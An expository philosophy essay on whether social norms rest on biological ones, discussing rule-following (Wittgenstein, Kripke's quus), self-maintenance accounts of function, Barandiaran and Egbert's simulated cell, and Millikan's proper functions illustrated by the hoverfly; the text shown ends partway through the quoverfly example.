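# Biological Norms, Social Norms and Rule-Following in Organisms and Machines

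## What a norm is and what it takes to follow one

A norm is a standard by which something can be correct or incorrect, or can go well or badly. Familiar examples are the rules people hold one another to, such as laws, table manners, the rules of games and the grammar of a language. Doctors and biologists use much the same vocabulary about organs and organisms. Something is wrong with a heart that no longer pumps enough blood, and a cardiologist who says so means more than that the heart is unusual. A dinner guest also does something wrong by starting to eat before the host sits down, in a house where people wait for the host. Philosophers disagree over whether "wrong" means the same in the two cases. Some hold that social norms are based on biological norms, while others hold that the two have little in common beyond the word "norm".

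A biological norm is a standard that holds, if it holds at all, for an organism or its parts because of how the organism stays alive or how it evolved. A social norm is a standard that the members of a group uphold by responding when someone follows or breaks it, for example with approval, correction or protest.

Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024) draw a similar distinction in *Normativity*. In their broad sense, normativity is present whenever someone evaluates a state of affairs against a standard. For example, a heart or a manufactured blood pump does its job better or worse, and a belief is true or false. In their narrow sense, normativity involves shared, enforceable standards that guide conduct. These standards go beyond momentary preferences and bind people by giving them reasons rather than by compelling them. They apply to anyone in the same circumstances, oneself included, and vary with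 context, so that a punch is acceptable in a boxing match but not in the street. The rule about waiting for the host is normative in this narrow sense, but the heart's function is not, because a heart cannot be given reasons.

The two cases therefore differ at least in how the standard applies. It is harder to say whether they also differ in where the standard comes from. The blood pump has what philosophers call a derived norm, one that a designer, user or observer sets. An intrinsic norm would come from the system's own activity. Schmidt and Rakoczy describe normativity in the broad sense as part of the evaluative stance that people take towards things. On that description, the heart, like the pump, may fail only by people's standards. Anyone who believes in biological norms in a stronger sense has to show that the heart would be failing even if nobody had ever evaluated one.

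### Norms and regularities

A regularity is a pattern in what happens, and it implies nothing about what should happen. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant distinguished laws by which everything does happen from laws by which everything ought to happen, and added that ethics must also consider the conditions under which what ought to happen frequently does not. The difference is clear when something departs from the expected pattern. If a comet arrives a week later than astronomers predicted, they correct the prediction, and nobody thinks the comet has made a mistake. But if a guest breaks a rule of etiquette by eating early, the guest apologises and the rule remains in force.

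The defining feature of a norm is the possibility of error. A "standard" that nothing could fail to meet would only describe what happens. Schmidt and Rakoczy make the same point about the force of norms, which, unlike physical force, presupposes that one could act otherwise.

How often something happens also does not determine whether it is correct. On a ward of patients with heart failure, weak pumping is typical, but those hearts are still working badly. Norms may nonetheless need regularity. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagined explorers among people who seem to talk, but whose sounds have no regular connection with what they do. He thought there was too little regularity to call this a language, and without a language these people could not be giving or obeying orders.

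### Conforming to a rule and following it

A second guest leaves her food alone until the host sits down, but only because she is not hungry. She conforms to the rule, which means that she does what it requires, whatever the cause. A third guest waits because that is the rule of the house. He follows the rule, which means that he does what it requires because the rule requires it. An observer who saw only the two plates could not tell which guest was following the rule.

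Kant gave the classic statement of this contrast. He wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but only rational beings can act according to the conception of laws, that is, on principles. By this test, the heart does not follow norms, whether it is healthy or sick.

People can follow a rule without having it explicitly in mind, although Kant's wording might suggest otherwise. Most competent speakers of a language, for example, cannot state its grammar. Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, argues that a chess player can follow the rules of chess without being able to state them accurately, or at all, provided that she can make judgements such as "you can't move the bishop like that". She has a normative attitude, in that she treats moves as correct or incorrect. Child compares her with a parrot or a machine that utters "2, 4,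 6, 8" and so on past 1000. Every sound conforms to the rule "add 2", but the parrot has no sense that 1002 is the right way to go on from 1000 and that 1004 would be wrong, and it is not trying to follow anything. Child also borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which a judge looks up the penalty for theft in a statute book. An anthropologist might record the same penalty in a study of how the nation treats its thieves, but the judge uses the statute book as a source of rules rather than as a work of anthropology.

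Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, treats following a rule as a kind of control. An air-conditioning system controls a room's temperature by keeping it within set limits across many disturbances, though a mechanical fault can always make it fail. Someone who follows a rule controls for conformity in the same robust but fallible way, but does so consciously and intentionally. Pettit recognizes that this sounds too intellectual, since people mostly follow rules out of habit. He answers that control can be on standby. A cowboy who rides behind the herd and sings still controls its direction so long as he would notice a stray and turn it back. Habit may lead someone to mistake a pepper for a tomato, but one bite alerts her to the mistake, and from then on she pays attention.

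These accounts disagree about how much consciousness and intention rule-following requires, but they agree that the right output is not enough. Wittgenstein imagines two people who yell and stamp their feet in such a way that a suitable set of rules would translate each yell and stamp into a legal chess move. He asks what right anyone would have to say that they were playing a game. The output proves little because, with enough freedom in choosing the translation, a great deal of behaviour conforms to a great many rules.

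Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss have pressed an objection to the whole distinction, which Child tries to answer. Wittgenstein said that at bottom people follow rules "blindly", without reasons. If so, the objection goes, nothing separates the person from the parrot. Child replies that the person runs out of reasons later than the objection supposes. Asked why she wrote 1002, she can say that "add 2" requires it. Asked why it requires that, she can say that this is going on in the same way as before. She can't say why that is the same, but her first reason was still a reason, and the parrot never had one. The reply is persuasive as far as it goes, but Child accepts that it leaves rule-following partly unexplained. He does not expect any account of following a rule that avoids using the notion itself, which is the kind of account that anyone hoping to explain rule-following from biology wants.

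### The rule-following problem

If the third guest waits because the rule requires it, there must be a fact about which rule he is following. Otherwise there would be no standard for judging his act right or wrong. The rule-following problem is the difficulty of saying what that fact is.

Wittgenstein introduced the problem of rule-following with a pupil who is learning to write out number series. The teacher has tested him on orders such as "+2" for numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher tells him to look at what he has done, but he doesn't understand and says that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he agrees with all of them. He has taken "+2" to mean that he should add 2 until he reaches 1000, then 4 until he reaches 2000, with the step growing by 2 again at every further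 thousand. His earlier answers fit both this rule and the usual one.

The teacher did not have the step to 1002 in mind when giving the order, nor the step from 1866 to 1868, nor the infinitely many others. This is a problem for the natural response that the teacher meant 1002. Ginsborg explains in *Wittgenstein on Going On* why it makes the original problem worse. The example at first seemed to show only that we cannot be sure which rule someone else is following. On the sceptical reading, which she sets out to reject, the teacher who looks back at his own mind is in no better position than someone observing the pupil.

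Saul Kripke turned this into a general argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that a person has so far added only numbers smaller than 57, and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus". Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes it with the sign ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
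x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

If the person meant quus and wants to keep using the word as before, she should now answer 5. Kripke agreed that the suggestion is crazy, but if it is false, some fact must make it false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic allows the person perfect memory and complete access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour. If no fact that rules out quus turns up even then, it is because none exists. The same argument applies to present meaning, so the doubt extends to every rule that anyone follows.

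Her past sums are no help, since they are all the same for plus and quus. She may object that she learned addition as a general instruction, not as a list of sums, and that this instruction determines what she should do. But this starts a regress, because an instruction consists of words or other signs, which can also be read in more than one way. In Ginsborg's example of the number series, the teacher may recall having thought "write the next number but one after every number you write", but perhaps by "every number" he meant every number up to 1000. He could add a further instruction to rule that out, but the same question would arise about that instruction. Wittgenstein concluded that any interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". If a rule needed an interpretation before it could require anything, the interpretation would need another, and nothing would ever count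 as obeying or breaking the rule.

A disposition is a more promising candidate, especially for anyone who thinks of people as organisms. Perhaps to mean plus is just to be disposed to give the sum when asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three problems for this proposal.

- *Finitude.* Human dispositions run out. Some numbers are so large that a person would die before taking them in, and a version of quus that departs from plus only for those numbers fits her dispositions perfectly. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay long before it got there, so dispositions can reach further than their actual exercise. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without any change in its physical make-up, whereas adding such numbers might take a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that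 she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, which is no reason to credit her with the talent now.
- *Error.* Some people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If her dispositions fix what she means, then she means some other function, for which 28 is the correct answer, and she has made no mistake.
- *Normativity.* A disposition settles what she will say. What she means by "plus" was supposed to settle what she should say.

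The normativity problem is the most contested, because some philosophers, including Glüer and Wikforss, deny that meaning alone determines what anyone ought to do. The error problem assumes only that some answers are incorrect, which nearly everyone accepts, and it applies unchanged to the heart. A diseased heart is disposed to pump weakly, so if its own dispositions set its standard, it is pumping exactly as it should. A biological account of norms must therefore base the standard on something in the organism or its history other than what the organism tends to do.

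The same is true of machines, including any adding machine that a person might be said to contain or be. Wittgenstein observed that people talk as if a machine already contained all its future movements, forgetting that its parts can bend, break off or melt. They are using the machine, or a drawing of it, as a symbol for one way of moving, but the actual machine may move differently. To call that a malfunction, one needs a standard such as the drawing, because the machine's physical parts alone do not supply one.

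Few philosophers conclude that there are no rules. Kripke himself called that conclusion "insane and intolerable" and offered, on Wittgenstein's behalf, an answer that appeals to agreement within a community. Ruth Millikan looks for the missing standard in evolutionary history. Wittgenstein wrote that obeying a rule is a practice, and that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, shown in what people call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases. John McDowell takes him to mean that it was a mistake to demand a deeper fact. On this reading, people who share the practice of adding can see what "add 2" requires, and there is no reason to expect that someone outside the practice could work this out from noises and marks.

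Ginsborg's own proposal bears most directly on creatures without language. She points out that the pupil is still learning. Children learn to copy numerals and continue series before they grasp any rule for doing so, and they come to grasp the rule partly by doing these things. On her view, the pupil who writes 1004 instead of 1002 goes wrong in a more primitive way than by breaking a rule, because what he writes does not fit what he did before. If such primitive fit exists, some correctness comes before rules. A sceptic can fairly ask what makes 1002 the number that fits, since the pupil thought 1004 did.

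### Three things that "rests on" can mean

The claim that social norms rest on biological norms contains several claims, which Wittgenstein's discussion of a signpost helps to separate. If we say only that travellers have learned to react to signposts in a certain way, he says, we have explained how they came to go by the sign but not yet what going by it consists in. Elsewhere he distinguishes what causes a person to follow a rule as he does from what justifies him in following it that way.

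There would be no social norms without living things that meet their biological norms. This causal claim is true but trivial. People need working hearts to follow etiquette, but they also need oxygen, and nobody concludes that etiquette is based on norms of oxygen. More detailed causal claims, such as that evolution has given humans an inborn psychology for norms, are not trivial, and psychologists argue over them. Settling those arguments would explain where the capacity for norms came from, but not what a norm is.

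The constitutive claim is that a tie to life is part of what makes a social norm a norm rather than a group habit. On this view, the rule about waiting for the host is a standard only because it connects, perhaps indirectly, with the needs of beings for whom things can go well or badly. Opponents reply that for the rule to be a norm, it is enough that people treat breaches of it as breaches.

The justificatory claim is that biological norms give people reasons to accept or keep social ones. It can hold even if the constitutive claim fails. For example, health justifies a household's rule that everyone washes their hands before dinner, but one can still maintain that the household makes it a rule by upholding it. The reverse is also possible. Even if every social norm were a norm because of some tie with life, a particular norm might be cruel or pointless, and the tie would be no reason to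 obey it. Many norms also require people to risk their health or lives for others, and a defender of the justificatory claim has to explain how a standard of staying alive could support those norms.

Both the constitutive and the justificatory claim are disputed. The wider question behind them is whether we can explain in causal, non-normative terms how norms come to exist at all. Schmidt and Rakoczy list this among the most pressing open questions.

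### Fixed programs and rules that can change

A second question is how running a fixed program differs from judging the rules for oneself. A fixed program is a way of producing behaviour that the system's own experience cannot alter. Pettit's air-conditioning system, in its simplest form, runs such a program. It adjusts the room whenever the temperature goes outside the limits, but nothing that happens in the room ever leads it to change the limits. The limits are its standard of error, the criterion by which a system counts an outcome as a mistake to be corrected. A guest, by contrast, can follow the rule about waiting for years and then decide that it is a bad rule, because the host is always late and the children go hungry. Rule revision means changing a rule, or the standard of error behind it, because one judges it to be inadequate.

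Many systems fall in between. A thermostat that learns when its owners come home changes its behaviour through experience, so it isn't a fixed program, but it may never change the standard by which its success is measured. The guest's case also leads back to the question about hearts and manners, because she needs a standard to judge a rule inadequate, and that standard must come from somewhere.

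There are four positions on where norms come from. The first holds that they come from self-maintenance, so there is a standard wherever a system has to keep up the conditions of its own existence and can fail to. The second holds that they come from natural selection, so a heart ought to pump because selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping. The third, which goes back to the French physician and philosopher Georges Canguilhem, holds that they come from the ability of living things to set new norms when circumstances change. The fourth holds that all norms are social and that nothing is correct or incorrect until the members of some group treat it that way, so a failing heart would be a failure only by the standards of the people who judge it.

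## Norms that come from an organism keeping itself alive

If norms come from self-maintenance, a heart ought to pump because the body that feeds and repairs it would otherwise die. Unlike a rock, which goes on existing without doing anything, an organism has to take in food, replace its worn-out parts and get rid of waste, and it can fail at any of these. Philosophers who start from this difference hope to find a standard in the organism itself.

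*Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) traces much of the idea to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote about the nature of life in the 1960s. Jonas pointed out that metabolism constantly replaces an organism's material. The organization of that material lasts, but only because of what the organism does. The organism's existence depends, in his words, on "something which has to be done in order to stay on at all". He concluded that an organism has a goal of its own, to continue to exist.

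In 2002 Andreas Weber and the biologist Francisco Varela combined Jonas's idea with the theory of autopoiesis, according to which a living thing is a network of processes that produces its own components. Their argument became central to enactivism, an approach in cognitive science that explains the mind through the activity of living bodies. For enactivists, things become good or bad for an organism because it has to keep producing itself. Sugar, in their view, has value as food only because there are organisms, such as bacteria, that live on it.

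Self-production alone is enough to distinguish a living organism from a dead one, but not to determine whether a living organism is doing well or badly. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added the requirement of adaptivity. An adaptive organism can distinguish changes that bring it closer to the limit of what it can survive from changes that take it further away, and it counteracts the dangerous ones before it reaches the limit. A bacterium is adaptive in this sense if it swims towards more sugar when it is running out.

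If the argument works, organisms have intrinsic norms, while artefacts have only derived ones. A coffee machine that now only heats water is broken in a café, but it works well for someone who wants tea. As Barandiaran and Egbert put it, nothing in the machine's own operation determines whether it is broken. The bacterium's need for sugar does not depend on anyone's purposes.

The argument also lets us judge whether a diseased heart pumps well by what the rest of the body needs, rather than by the heart's own dispositions. The brain and kidneys need more blood than a weak heart delivers, and the heart in turn needs them.

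### Organizational closure

In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) turned this line of thought into a definition of function based on organizational closure, an arrangement in which each part depends on others in the same system and helps to sustain them. A cell's membrane, for example, keeps the chemicals inside concentrated enough to react, and those reactions produce the molecules that the cell uses to repair its membrane. The cell therefore cannot exist without its own activity, though it also needs a suitable environment.

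Mossio and colleagues argue that closure explains why a function seems to account for a part's existence and why it sets a standard. Hearts exist partly because they pump, since a body whose heart did not pump would not survive to maintain it. A closed system must also behave in certain ways or it will cease to exist, and Mossio and colleagues conclude that the conditions of its existence are the norms of its activity.

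On their definition, a trait has a function if it meets three conditions:

- The trait helps to maintain the organization of the system.
- The organization of the system helps to produce and maintain the trait.
- The system is differentiated, which means that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all three. Oxygen also helps maintain the body, but the body does not produce it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful rather than functional. A trait can have a function without being vital. Blind people survive, but they have to find food and move around in other ways. Mossio and colleagues describe this as a shift to a different "regime of self-maintenance", meaning a different way for the same kind of organism to stay alive. Eyes have a function because sighted people's regime depends on them.

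A trait is dysfunctional when the body still produces and maintains it but the trait no longer makes its contribution to maintaining the body. This seems to conflict with the claim that a trait has a function only if it helps maintain the body, because a heart that contributes nothing would then have no function to fail at. Mossio and colleagues avoid the problem by assigning functions to types of trait in classes of organism. The failed heart is still a heart, and in organisms of that class hearts maintain the body by pumping. However, the standard was supposed to come from the individual organism's own activity, and it now depends partly on how the organism is classified.

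Reproduction is a second difficulty, because a womb has a function but does not help to keep its owner alive. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive traits are not part of the closure of any individual organism. They later argued that parents and offspring belong to a larger organization that maintains itself across generations. That fits the womb into the theory, but the thing that maintains itself is then no longer a single living body.

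### The candle flame

A candle flame also maintains itself. Its heat keeps the temperature high enough for combustion and vaporizes more wax, and the rising air draws in oxygen and carries away waste gases. If the flame stopped doing these things, it would go out. Yet nobody thinks a flame makes a mistake when it goes out in a draught. If self-maintenance creates norms, it seems to create them for far too many things, including flames.

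Mossio and colleagues consider the flame and reply that it lacks differentiation. It contains many kinds of molecule, but they all contribute to one overall pattern, so no part has a separate job. They compare it to a chemical that only makes copies of itself, which maintains itself but has no parts with functions. Suppose some of the chemical's molecules begin to make a different substance, which forms a membrane around the rest and keeps the raw materials concentrated. The copying molecules and the membrane now contribute to maintaining the system in different ways, so each has a function.

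This explains why the parts of a flame have no functions, but it does not fully answer the objection. Mossio and colleagues hold that a flame has organizational closure, and their argument for norms relies on closure alone. Their argument would therefore imply that the flame as a whole ought to keep burning.

Later versions of the theory make closure harder to achieve. *Organizational accounts of malfunction* (Barandiaran, 2025) describes a version based on constraints. A constraint affects a process without being used up in it, as an enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. To achieve closure, a system must produce a set of constraints that depend on one another. Cells do this, because enzymes help to make other enzymes, but whirlwinds and similar physical patterns do not. Stricter definitions can exclude the flame, but not obviously every counterexample. The philosopher Justin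 Garson points to panic attacks, in which fear produces bodily symptoms that cause more fear. A panic attack arguably has several parts that sustain one another in different ways, but it would be odd to say that each part ought to keep the attack going.

### Two problems about staying alive

"Stay alive" is a crude standard, even if organisms are the right place to look for norms. Barandiaran and Egbert identify two problems with how earlier researchers modeled it scientifically.

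The models usually followed the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who described survival in terms of "essential variables" such as temperature or the level of food in the body. An organism stays alive as long as these variables remain within certain limits. If a cell bursts above 57°C, for example, its norm is to stay below that temperature, and it either meets this norm or dies. This account leaves out a cell that is doing badly but could still recover. A norm should allow for degrees of failure, and for failures that the organism can put right.

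The other problem is that models separated what sets the norm from what follows it. In some, the researcher chose the limits and studied how a simulated animal could behave to stay within them. In others, the limits came from a simulated metabolism, but the organism had no behavior that could help it stay within them. Neither kind shows how an organism could follow a norm that its own activity has set.

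### A simulated cell

Barandiaran and Egbert's own model starts with a very simple metabolism. It contains food, F, and a chemical, A, that stands for everything in the cell's metabolism. A turns food into more A, and it also decays. Square brackets stand for concentrations, and with the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, the equation is:

d[A]/dt = 0.5[F][A]² − 0.075[A]³ − [A]

The first term is the production of new A. The second is the reverse reaction, which turns A back into food, and the third is decay. Because production depends on the square of [A], a cell with very little A can't make more of it fast enough to replace what it loses.

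When [F] stays at 1.4, a cell that starts with [A] above about 1.76 settles at a stable [A] of 7.57. If the cell starts below 1.76, [A] falls to zero, which represents death. If [F] stays below about 1.09, every cell dies, however much A it starts with. These limits follow from the reactions. Barandiaran and Egbert chose the reaction rates but did not set the limits separately.

The results divide the possible states of a living cell into three regions. In the *viable* region, the cell will survive if its surroundings stay as they are. In the *precarious* region, it is alive but will die unless it gets more food. In the *terminal* region, it is still alive but nothing can save it, because food cannot enter the cell quickly enough. The precarious region solves the problem of degrees, because a cell can enter it and recover.

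Barandiaran and Egbert use what they call the normative field to measure how serious the cell's situation is. For each point in the precarious region, the field gives the slowest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back to the viable region in time. A cell with little food around it but plenty of A needs only a slow increase, because its reserves will last for a while, whereas a cell with little of either needs a rapid one.

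Barandiaran and Egbert then let the cell move. They placed it in a two-dimensional environment where food was most concentrated at one point, and gave it a simplified version of the way the bacterium *E. coli* swims. The cell moves in a straight line while the food around it is increasing and turns in a random direction when the food is decreasing. It measures the change with random errors, so it sometimes goes the wrong way.

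Three typical runs began at different distances from the richest food. One cell began in the precarious region and moved towards the food, then away from it, and then back into the viable region. It left that region once more before returning to stay. It would have died if it had not moved. Another cell also headed for the food after a poor start, but it was too slow and entered the terminal region. The third cell survived. In a simplified version without random errors, cells always moved straight towards the food, and they survived from a wider range of starting states than cells that could not move.

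Barandiaran and Egbert call behaviour "norm-following" if its effect correlates positively with the normative field, meaning that the behaviour changes the food supply in the direction the cell needs. By this definition, the cell that died was following the norm for much of the time, but too slowly to survive. The definition therefore separates acting correctly from succeeding, as an account of norms should.

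Barandiaran and Egbert's model does not separate following a norm from conforming to it. The simulated cell responds only to changes in the concentration of food, [F]. Its level of A has no effect on where it goes, so a cell that is about to die behaves in the same way as one with ample reserves. The cell does what the norm requires, but not because the norm requires it. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge this limitation, saying that such a system follows its norms "blindly". Their model shows how one system can both set a norm and meet it, but the cell meets its norm only because more food always happens to be good for it.

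They suggest making the cell's movements depend on [A] as well, which would causally link what sets the norm to what the cell does. Many real bacteria do something similar. *Campylobacter jejuni*, for example, moves according to the state of its own energy supply. The cell would still not meet Kant's requirement that one act on the conception of a rule, and nobody can correct a bacterium, which matters to those who hold that all norms are social.

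A link to one internal chemical would also leave the organism insensitive to much of its normative field. People can feel hunger and cold but not a deadly dose of radiation, though avoiding one is as important to their survival as eating. Organisms seem to manage by responding to signs that usually accompany what is good for them, as the simulated cell responds to food. This leaves the question of what makes such a response the organism's own attempt to stay alive rather than a tendency that happens to keep it alive.

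Non-living systems can appear to preserve themselves. James Dixon and colleagues placed metal beads in a thin layer of oil and applied a high voltage. The beads formed tree-like structures that repaired themselves when damaged, moved towards sources of charge and changed shape to get around obstacles. This behaviour can also be described as a tendency towards states in which the system produces entropy, and so uses up the energy difference that drives it, at a higher rate. The tree's survival may be only a side effect. If so, behaviour that looks like self-preservation is not enough to show that a system, including a simulated cell, has a norm of self-preservation.

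### Organs that work badly

The normative field can also apply to the parts of an organism. Saborido, Moreno and Mossio later treated a part as either having a function or not, with no degrees in between, and explained malfunction through regulation. Their example is a person in danger whose nervous system prepares the body to run. The heart pumps faster, but a coronary artery fails to widen enough for the extra blood. The artery works well enough for a body at rest, but it malfunctions because it can't make the change that regulation requires.

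Barandiaran objects that this leaves out obvious cases. An artery that becomes too narrow even for a body at rest would not be malfunctioning, because no regulatory signal has asked it to change. Nor would a nervous system that failed to respond to danger, unless some higher system regulated it. He proposes to judge each part by whether it changes things in the direction, and at the speed, that the rest of the organism needs in order to survive. This gives three ways of going wrong, which he illustrates with the regulation of body temperature:

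- *Subfunction.* The body is too cold and the mechanism warms it, but too slowly.
- *Malfunction.* The mechanism cools a body that needs warming, or changes the temperature at random.
- *Nonfunction.* The mechanism does nothing when the body needs it to act.

The standard is a minimum rate of change, so something can count as going wrong before an organism is close to death. An animal that has not eaten since yesterday needs to start eating fast enough to prevent starvation, though it need not eat its fill at once. The longer it waits, the faster it must eat.

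A critic could reply that an organism often compensates for a part that fails. If one kidney stops working and the other filters all the blood, the body gets what it needs, and nothing seems wrong. Barandiaran answers that compensation puts a strain on the organism. The healthy kidney works harder, which can scar its filters over the years and shorten the person's life. This answer works well where the strain does lasting harm, but many kidney donors live long and healthy lives. He can still point out that the rest of a donor's body, including the arrangement of its blood vessels, is set up for two kidneys. That is true, but the standard then depends less on survival and more on the body's normal structure.

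He also considers a farmer who unknowingly gives more food to rabbits with brown eyes because they remind her of an old girlfriend. Brown eyes help these rabbits survive, but it would be strange to call attracting the farmer their function. Barandiaran replies that a trait is functional only if the organism's other traits depend on what it contributes. A new mutation can meet this condition the first time it appears, so he does not need a history of selection to separate functions from lucky effects. His account helps doctors and biologists describe how badly a part is working, although he accepts that mapping the full normative field of a real organism may be impossible.

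### Whether the cell "should" move

All of this gives a measure of how close an organism is to death and what would save it. It is less clear that it gives a norm. The following toy example, made up purely for illustration, shows where the "should" comes in. Let m be the amount of metabolic material in a cell, and f the food in its surroundings:

dm/dt = f·m²/(1 + m²) − 0.4m

The first term is production and the second is decay. With f = 1, they balance at m = 2 and at m = 0.5. A cell with m above 0.5 settles at 2, and one that starts below 0.5 dies. With f = 0.7, decay is always faster than production, so m falls whatever its starting value. The fall to 0.5 takes about 20 units of time from m = 2 and about 10 from m = 1. If the cell reaches a place where f = 1 before m falls below 0.5, it recovers.

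Suppose a cell with m = 1 is in the poorer place and could reach the richer one in 5 units of time. It will die if it stays and live if it moves now. Anyone who can solve the equation can check these predictions, but nothing in the equation corresponds to the further claim that the cell should move. Death, at m = 0, is as stable an outcome as life, at m = 2. A mathematician could just as easily calculate the smallest reduction in food that would kill a healthy cell, and then measure how well the cell's behaviour matched that. The mathematics does not show why the calculation about survival describes a norm and the one about death does not.

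A defender of the account can reply that the two outcomes are not equivalent, because at m = 0 there is no longer a cell. Barandiaran and Egbert support this kind of reply with an argument from Kant. Hume had argued that no description of how something is can show how it ought to be. They answer that norms come from what makes a thing possible, not from a description of what it happens to do. They compare the rule against lying. If everybody lied all the time, nobody could communicate by speaking, so spoken communication depends on truthfulness. In the same way, a cell's existence depends on finding food.

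Many things depend on certain conditions to exist. Rain depends on the sun warming the sea, but it does not follow that the sun ought to warm the sea. Defenders of organizational closure will reply that the parts of an organism sustain one another, whereas rain does nothing to sustain the sun. This difference is real and may explain why organisms are so unlike the weather, but it is a difference in how causes are arranged. If one-way dependence does not create an "ought", it is hard to see why mutual dependence would.

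The step seems more convincing than it is partly because of the words we use to describe organisms. Saying that a cell "acts" or "does something in order to survive" already suggests an agent with an aim. In the theory of closure, these phrases stand for causal processes that help keep the cell in existence, and when we describe those processes directly, the "ought" is harder to find.

One way to fill the gap is to add the premise that it is good for an organism to continue to exist. The philosopher Peter McLaughlin accepts an assumption of this kind, and many people would agree with him, at least about animals. With this premise, it follows that the cell's movement towards food is good for it. But the premise is itself a claim about value, and organizational closure was supposed to explain where such values come from.

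Another way is to define a biological norm as a condition of an organism's self-maintenance, and to defend the definition by its usefulness in biology and medicine. Barandiaran comes close to this when he writes that functions explain how organisms exist without themselves being causes. He would not call it just a definition, since he thinks the norms belong to the organism and not to the observer. But the definition is easier to defend than that stronger claim, and it still lets us state facts that don't depend on an observer, such as that the cell in the poorer place is declining and how long it has left. The definition gives neither the cell nor anyone else a reason to care about the outcome. A philosopher such as Mark Okrent, who wants to explain the norms people live by in terms of the goals of organisms, needs more than a measure of survival.

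## Norms that come from natural selection

If norms come from natural selection, a heart ought to pump because earlier hearts pumped, and their pumping is part of why hearts exist today. The standard depends on the heart's ancestry rather than on what the body needs now. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed this view in a 1984 book and defended it in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989).

Her central notion is the proper function, the effect for which selection favoured a trait and which the trait is therefore supposed to have. Roughly, an item has the proper function of doing F if one of these is true:

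- The item is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of their copies. Those earlier items did F, partly because of the features it has copied from them, and it exists because they did.
- The item is the product of a device that has F as its own proper function in the circumstances, and that normally does F by producing something like this item.

Hearts get their function from a history of copying. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan adds that this history must also include competition, since otherwise every stage of a repeating cycle would have a function. Rain fills the lakes, the lakes feed the clouds and the clouds produce more rain, but there were never competing clouds that disappeared because they did not rain, so no stage of this cycle has a proper function. A candle flame lacks one for the same reason.

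Pumping is still the proper function of a diseased heart that cannot pump, because that function depends on what ancestral hearts did. Likewise, a mating display is still for attracting a mate even if most performances attract none. Descent also explains why a heart that cannot pump counts as a heart. Mossio and colleagues rely on classes of organism, whereas Millikan classifies organs by what they are copies of. On her account, similarity is not enough to make something a heart, just as a piece of driftwood that looks exactly like an oar is not an oar.

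Millikan calls proper functions normative but not evaluative. For her, a norm is any measure that the facts can depart from, so even an average is a kind of norm, though a proper function is not an average. When she says that a heart is supposed to pump, she does not mean that it would be good if it did. She therefore does not try to supply the "should" that was missing from the simulated cell.

Some critics object that "function" can't mean anything about selection, because William Harvey discovered the heart's function two centuries before Darwin. Millikan answers that her definition is a theory of what functions are, as "water is H₂O" is a theory of what water is, and not an analysis of what people have in mind when they use the word. Neander (1991) also identifies proper functions with selected effects, but thinks that the theory can be defended as an analysis of a concept and that biology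 needs a normative concept of this kind.

### The hoverfly's rule

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, used this theory to answer Kripke's sceptic, who asks what makes it true that someone means plus and not quus. She argues that to mean to follow a rule is to have following it as a purpose, and that a mistake is a failure to achieve that purpose. Having such a purpose cannot always require having a statement of the rule in mind, because any statement would start the regress of interpretations again. Some purposes must therefore guide people who do not represent them. Millikan calls these unexpressed purposes and argues that they are biological, like the purpose of a heart.

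Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. The biologists Collett and Land found that he does not turn towards the female and track her. He turns away and accelerates in a straight line that will meet her path. Females are all about the same size, so he first sees them at about the same distance, 0.7 metres. They cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at 30 to 35 metres per second squared. Because these figures hardly vary, he can intercept a female by responding only to the image on his retina. As Millikan states the rule, the turn equals the signed angle of the image from the centre, minus a tenth of its angular velocity in degrees per second, plus or minus 180°:

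turn = angle − (angular velocity ÷ 10) ± 180°

Suppose the image is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second. The subtraction gives 50°, and taking away 180° gives −130°, a turn of 130° in the opposite direction.

Millikan chose this example because the fly seems so unlikely to consult any inner statement of the rule. He has inherited a mechanism that spread partly because it made earlier males turn this way and so reach females. The same mechanism makes him conspicuous to predators, but that did not help it spread. The fly's biological purposes therefore include conforming to the rule but not attracting predators.

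A blind male fly still has this purpose, although he has no disposition to conform to the rule. If the wind blows a male round to the correct heading, he conforms only by accident. In Millikan's terms, he shows a competence only when he conforms in the way that explains his ancestors' successes. This lets her distinguish conforming to a rule from something closer to following it, but the fly still differs from the guest who waits for the host, because only the guest could notice that he had broken the rule.

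Millikan calls the rule about the retinal image proximal, because it concerns what happens at the fly's own body. Following it is the male's means of following a distal rule, "If you see a female, catch it." He often fails, since he also chases pebbles, distant birds and, in Collett and Land's work, dried peas and blocks of wood. His behaviour fits the rule "chase anything that looks about this big" much better. Millikan denies that his purpose is to follow that rule, because males left descendants only when they caught females. How often he succeeds doesn't affect what his purpose is, just as the purpose of a sperm's tail is to get it to an egg even though very few sperm reach one.

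### The quoverfly

Millikan then constructs a rival like quus, the "quoverfly rule". It requires the same turns as the hoverfly rule, except that the male should do nothing if the image is moving at between 500° and 510° per second. If no female ever passed a male at an angle that produced an image of that speed, both rules fit every past success.

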